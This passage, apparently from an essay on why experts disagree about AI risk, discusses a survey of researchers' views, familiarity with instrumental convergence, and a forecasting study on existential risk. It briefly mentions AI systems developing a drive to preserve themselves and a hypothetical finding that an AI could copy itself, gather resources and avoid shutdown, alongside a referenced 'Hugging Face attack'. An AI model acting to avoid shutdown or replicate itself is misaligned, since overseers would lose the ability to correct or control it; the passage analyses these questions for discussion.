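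Field found two clusters of opinion. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. People in the other cluster see AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Field calls these distinct world views, but he links two beliefs whenever their correlation is at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents must hold a mixture of the two views. For instance, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% must have agreed with both.

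The people who worried least were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. Among all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. The paper's summary puts the share who had heard of it at only 21%, which does not fit this result. Field concludes that AI safety researchers need to explain their basic concepts better.

That may help, but worry could also lead to familiarity. Researchers who find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and learn the terms than those who find it silly. Sceptics' unfamiliarity with the terms therefore does not show that they are wrong. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. LeCun, who has publicly argued with Russell about the coffee robot, plainly understands instrumental convergence and still rejects the conclusion.

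Field found a smaller gap in knowledge among the most worried respondents, who knew slightly less about practical machine learning. His comparison of professions is even weaker, because at most about ten of his respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from a fellowship he also belonged to.

Researchers' forecasts seem to depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The company researchers may know more, since they work with unreleased models, or Ó hÉigeartaigh may be right that people who believe in current methods are more likely to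 join those companies.

Fisher and Severini think that the disagreement is mostly about history. People who expect AI to transform society assume, as Kurzweil does, that technology as a whole keeps accelerating even when a particular invention reaches its limit. Sceptics see slow adoption and failed promises in the same past. Knowing how an LLM works is not enough to predict which pattern the next twenty years will follow. Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to mood, and described himself as "mildly depressed". These differences explain why technical experts can disagree so widely, but some of the questions are becoming less philosophical as measurements accumulate.

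In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would narrow disagreement about the danger from AI. Twenty-two people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, spent weeks exchanging arguments and looking for the facts on which they differed. The concerned group, all specialists in the subject, gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither side moved much towards the other. Both had heard the other's best arguments at length, so ignorance of those arguments cannot explain most of the gap.

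The two groups' forecasts were much closer when they were asked about the next thousand years and a broader range of harm, which included great unhappiness as well as extinction or a large fall in population. The sceptics put the chance of such harm at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The sceptics saw some danger in AI, but they expected change to come slowly and wanted stronger evidence before forecasting a catastrophe this century.

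The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they identified was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Yet they expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. The Hugging Face attack was close enough to the event they had described to make a second round worthwhile, though it was not quite the same. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether a real incident can change their minds when weeks of argument did not.
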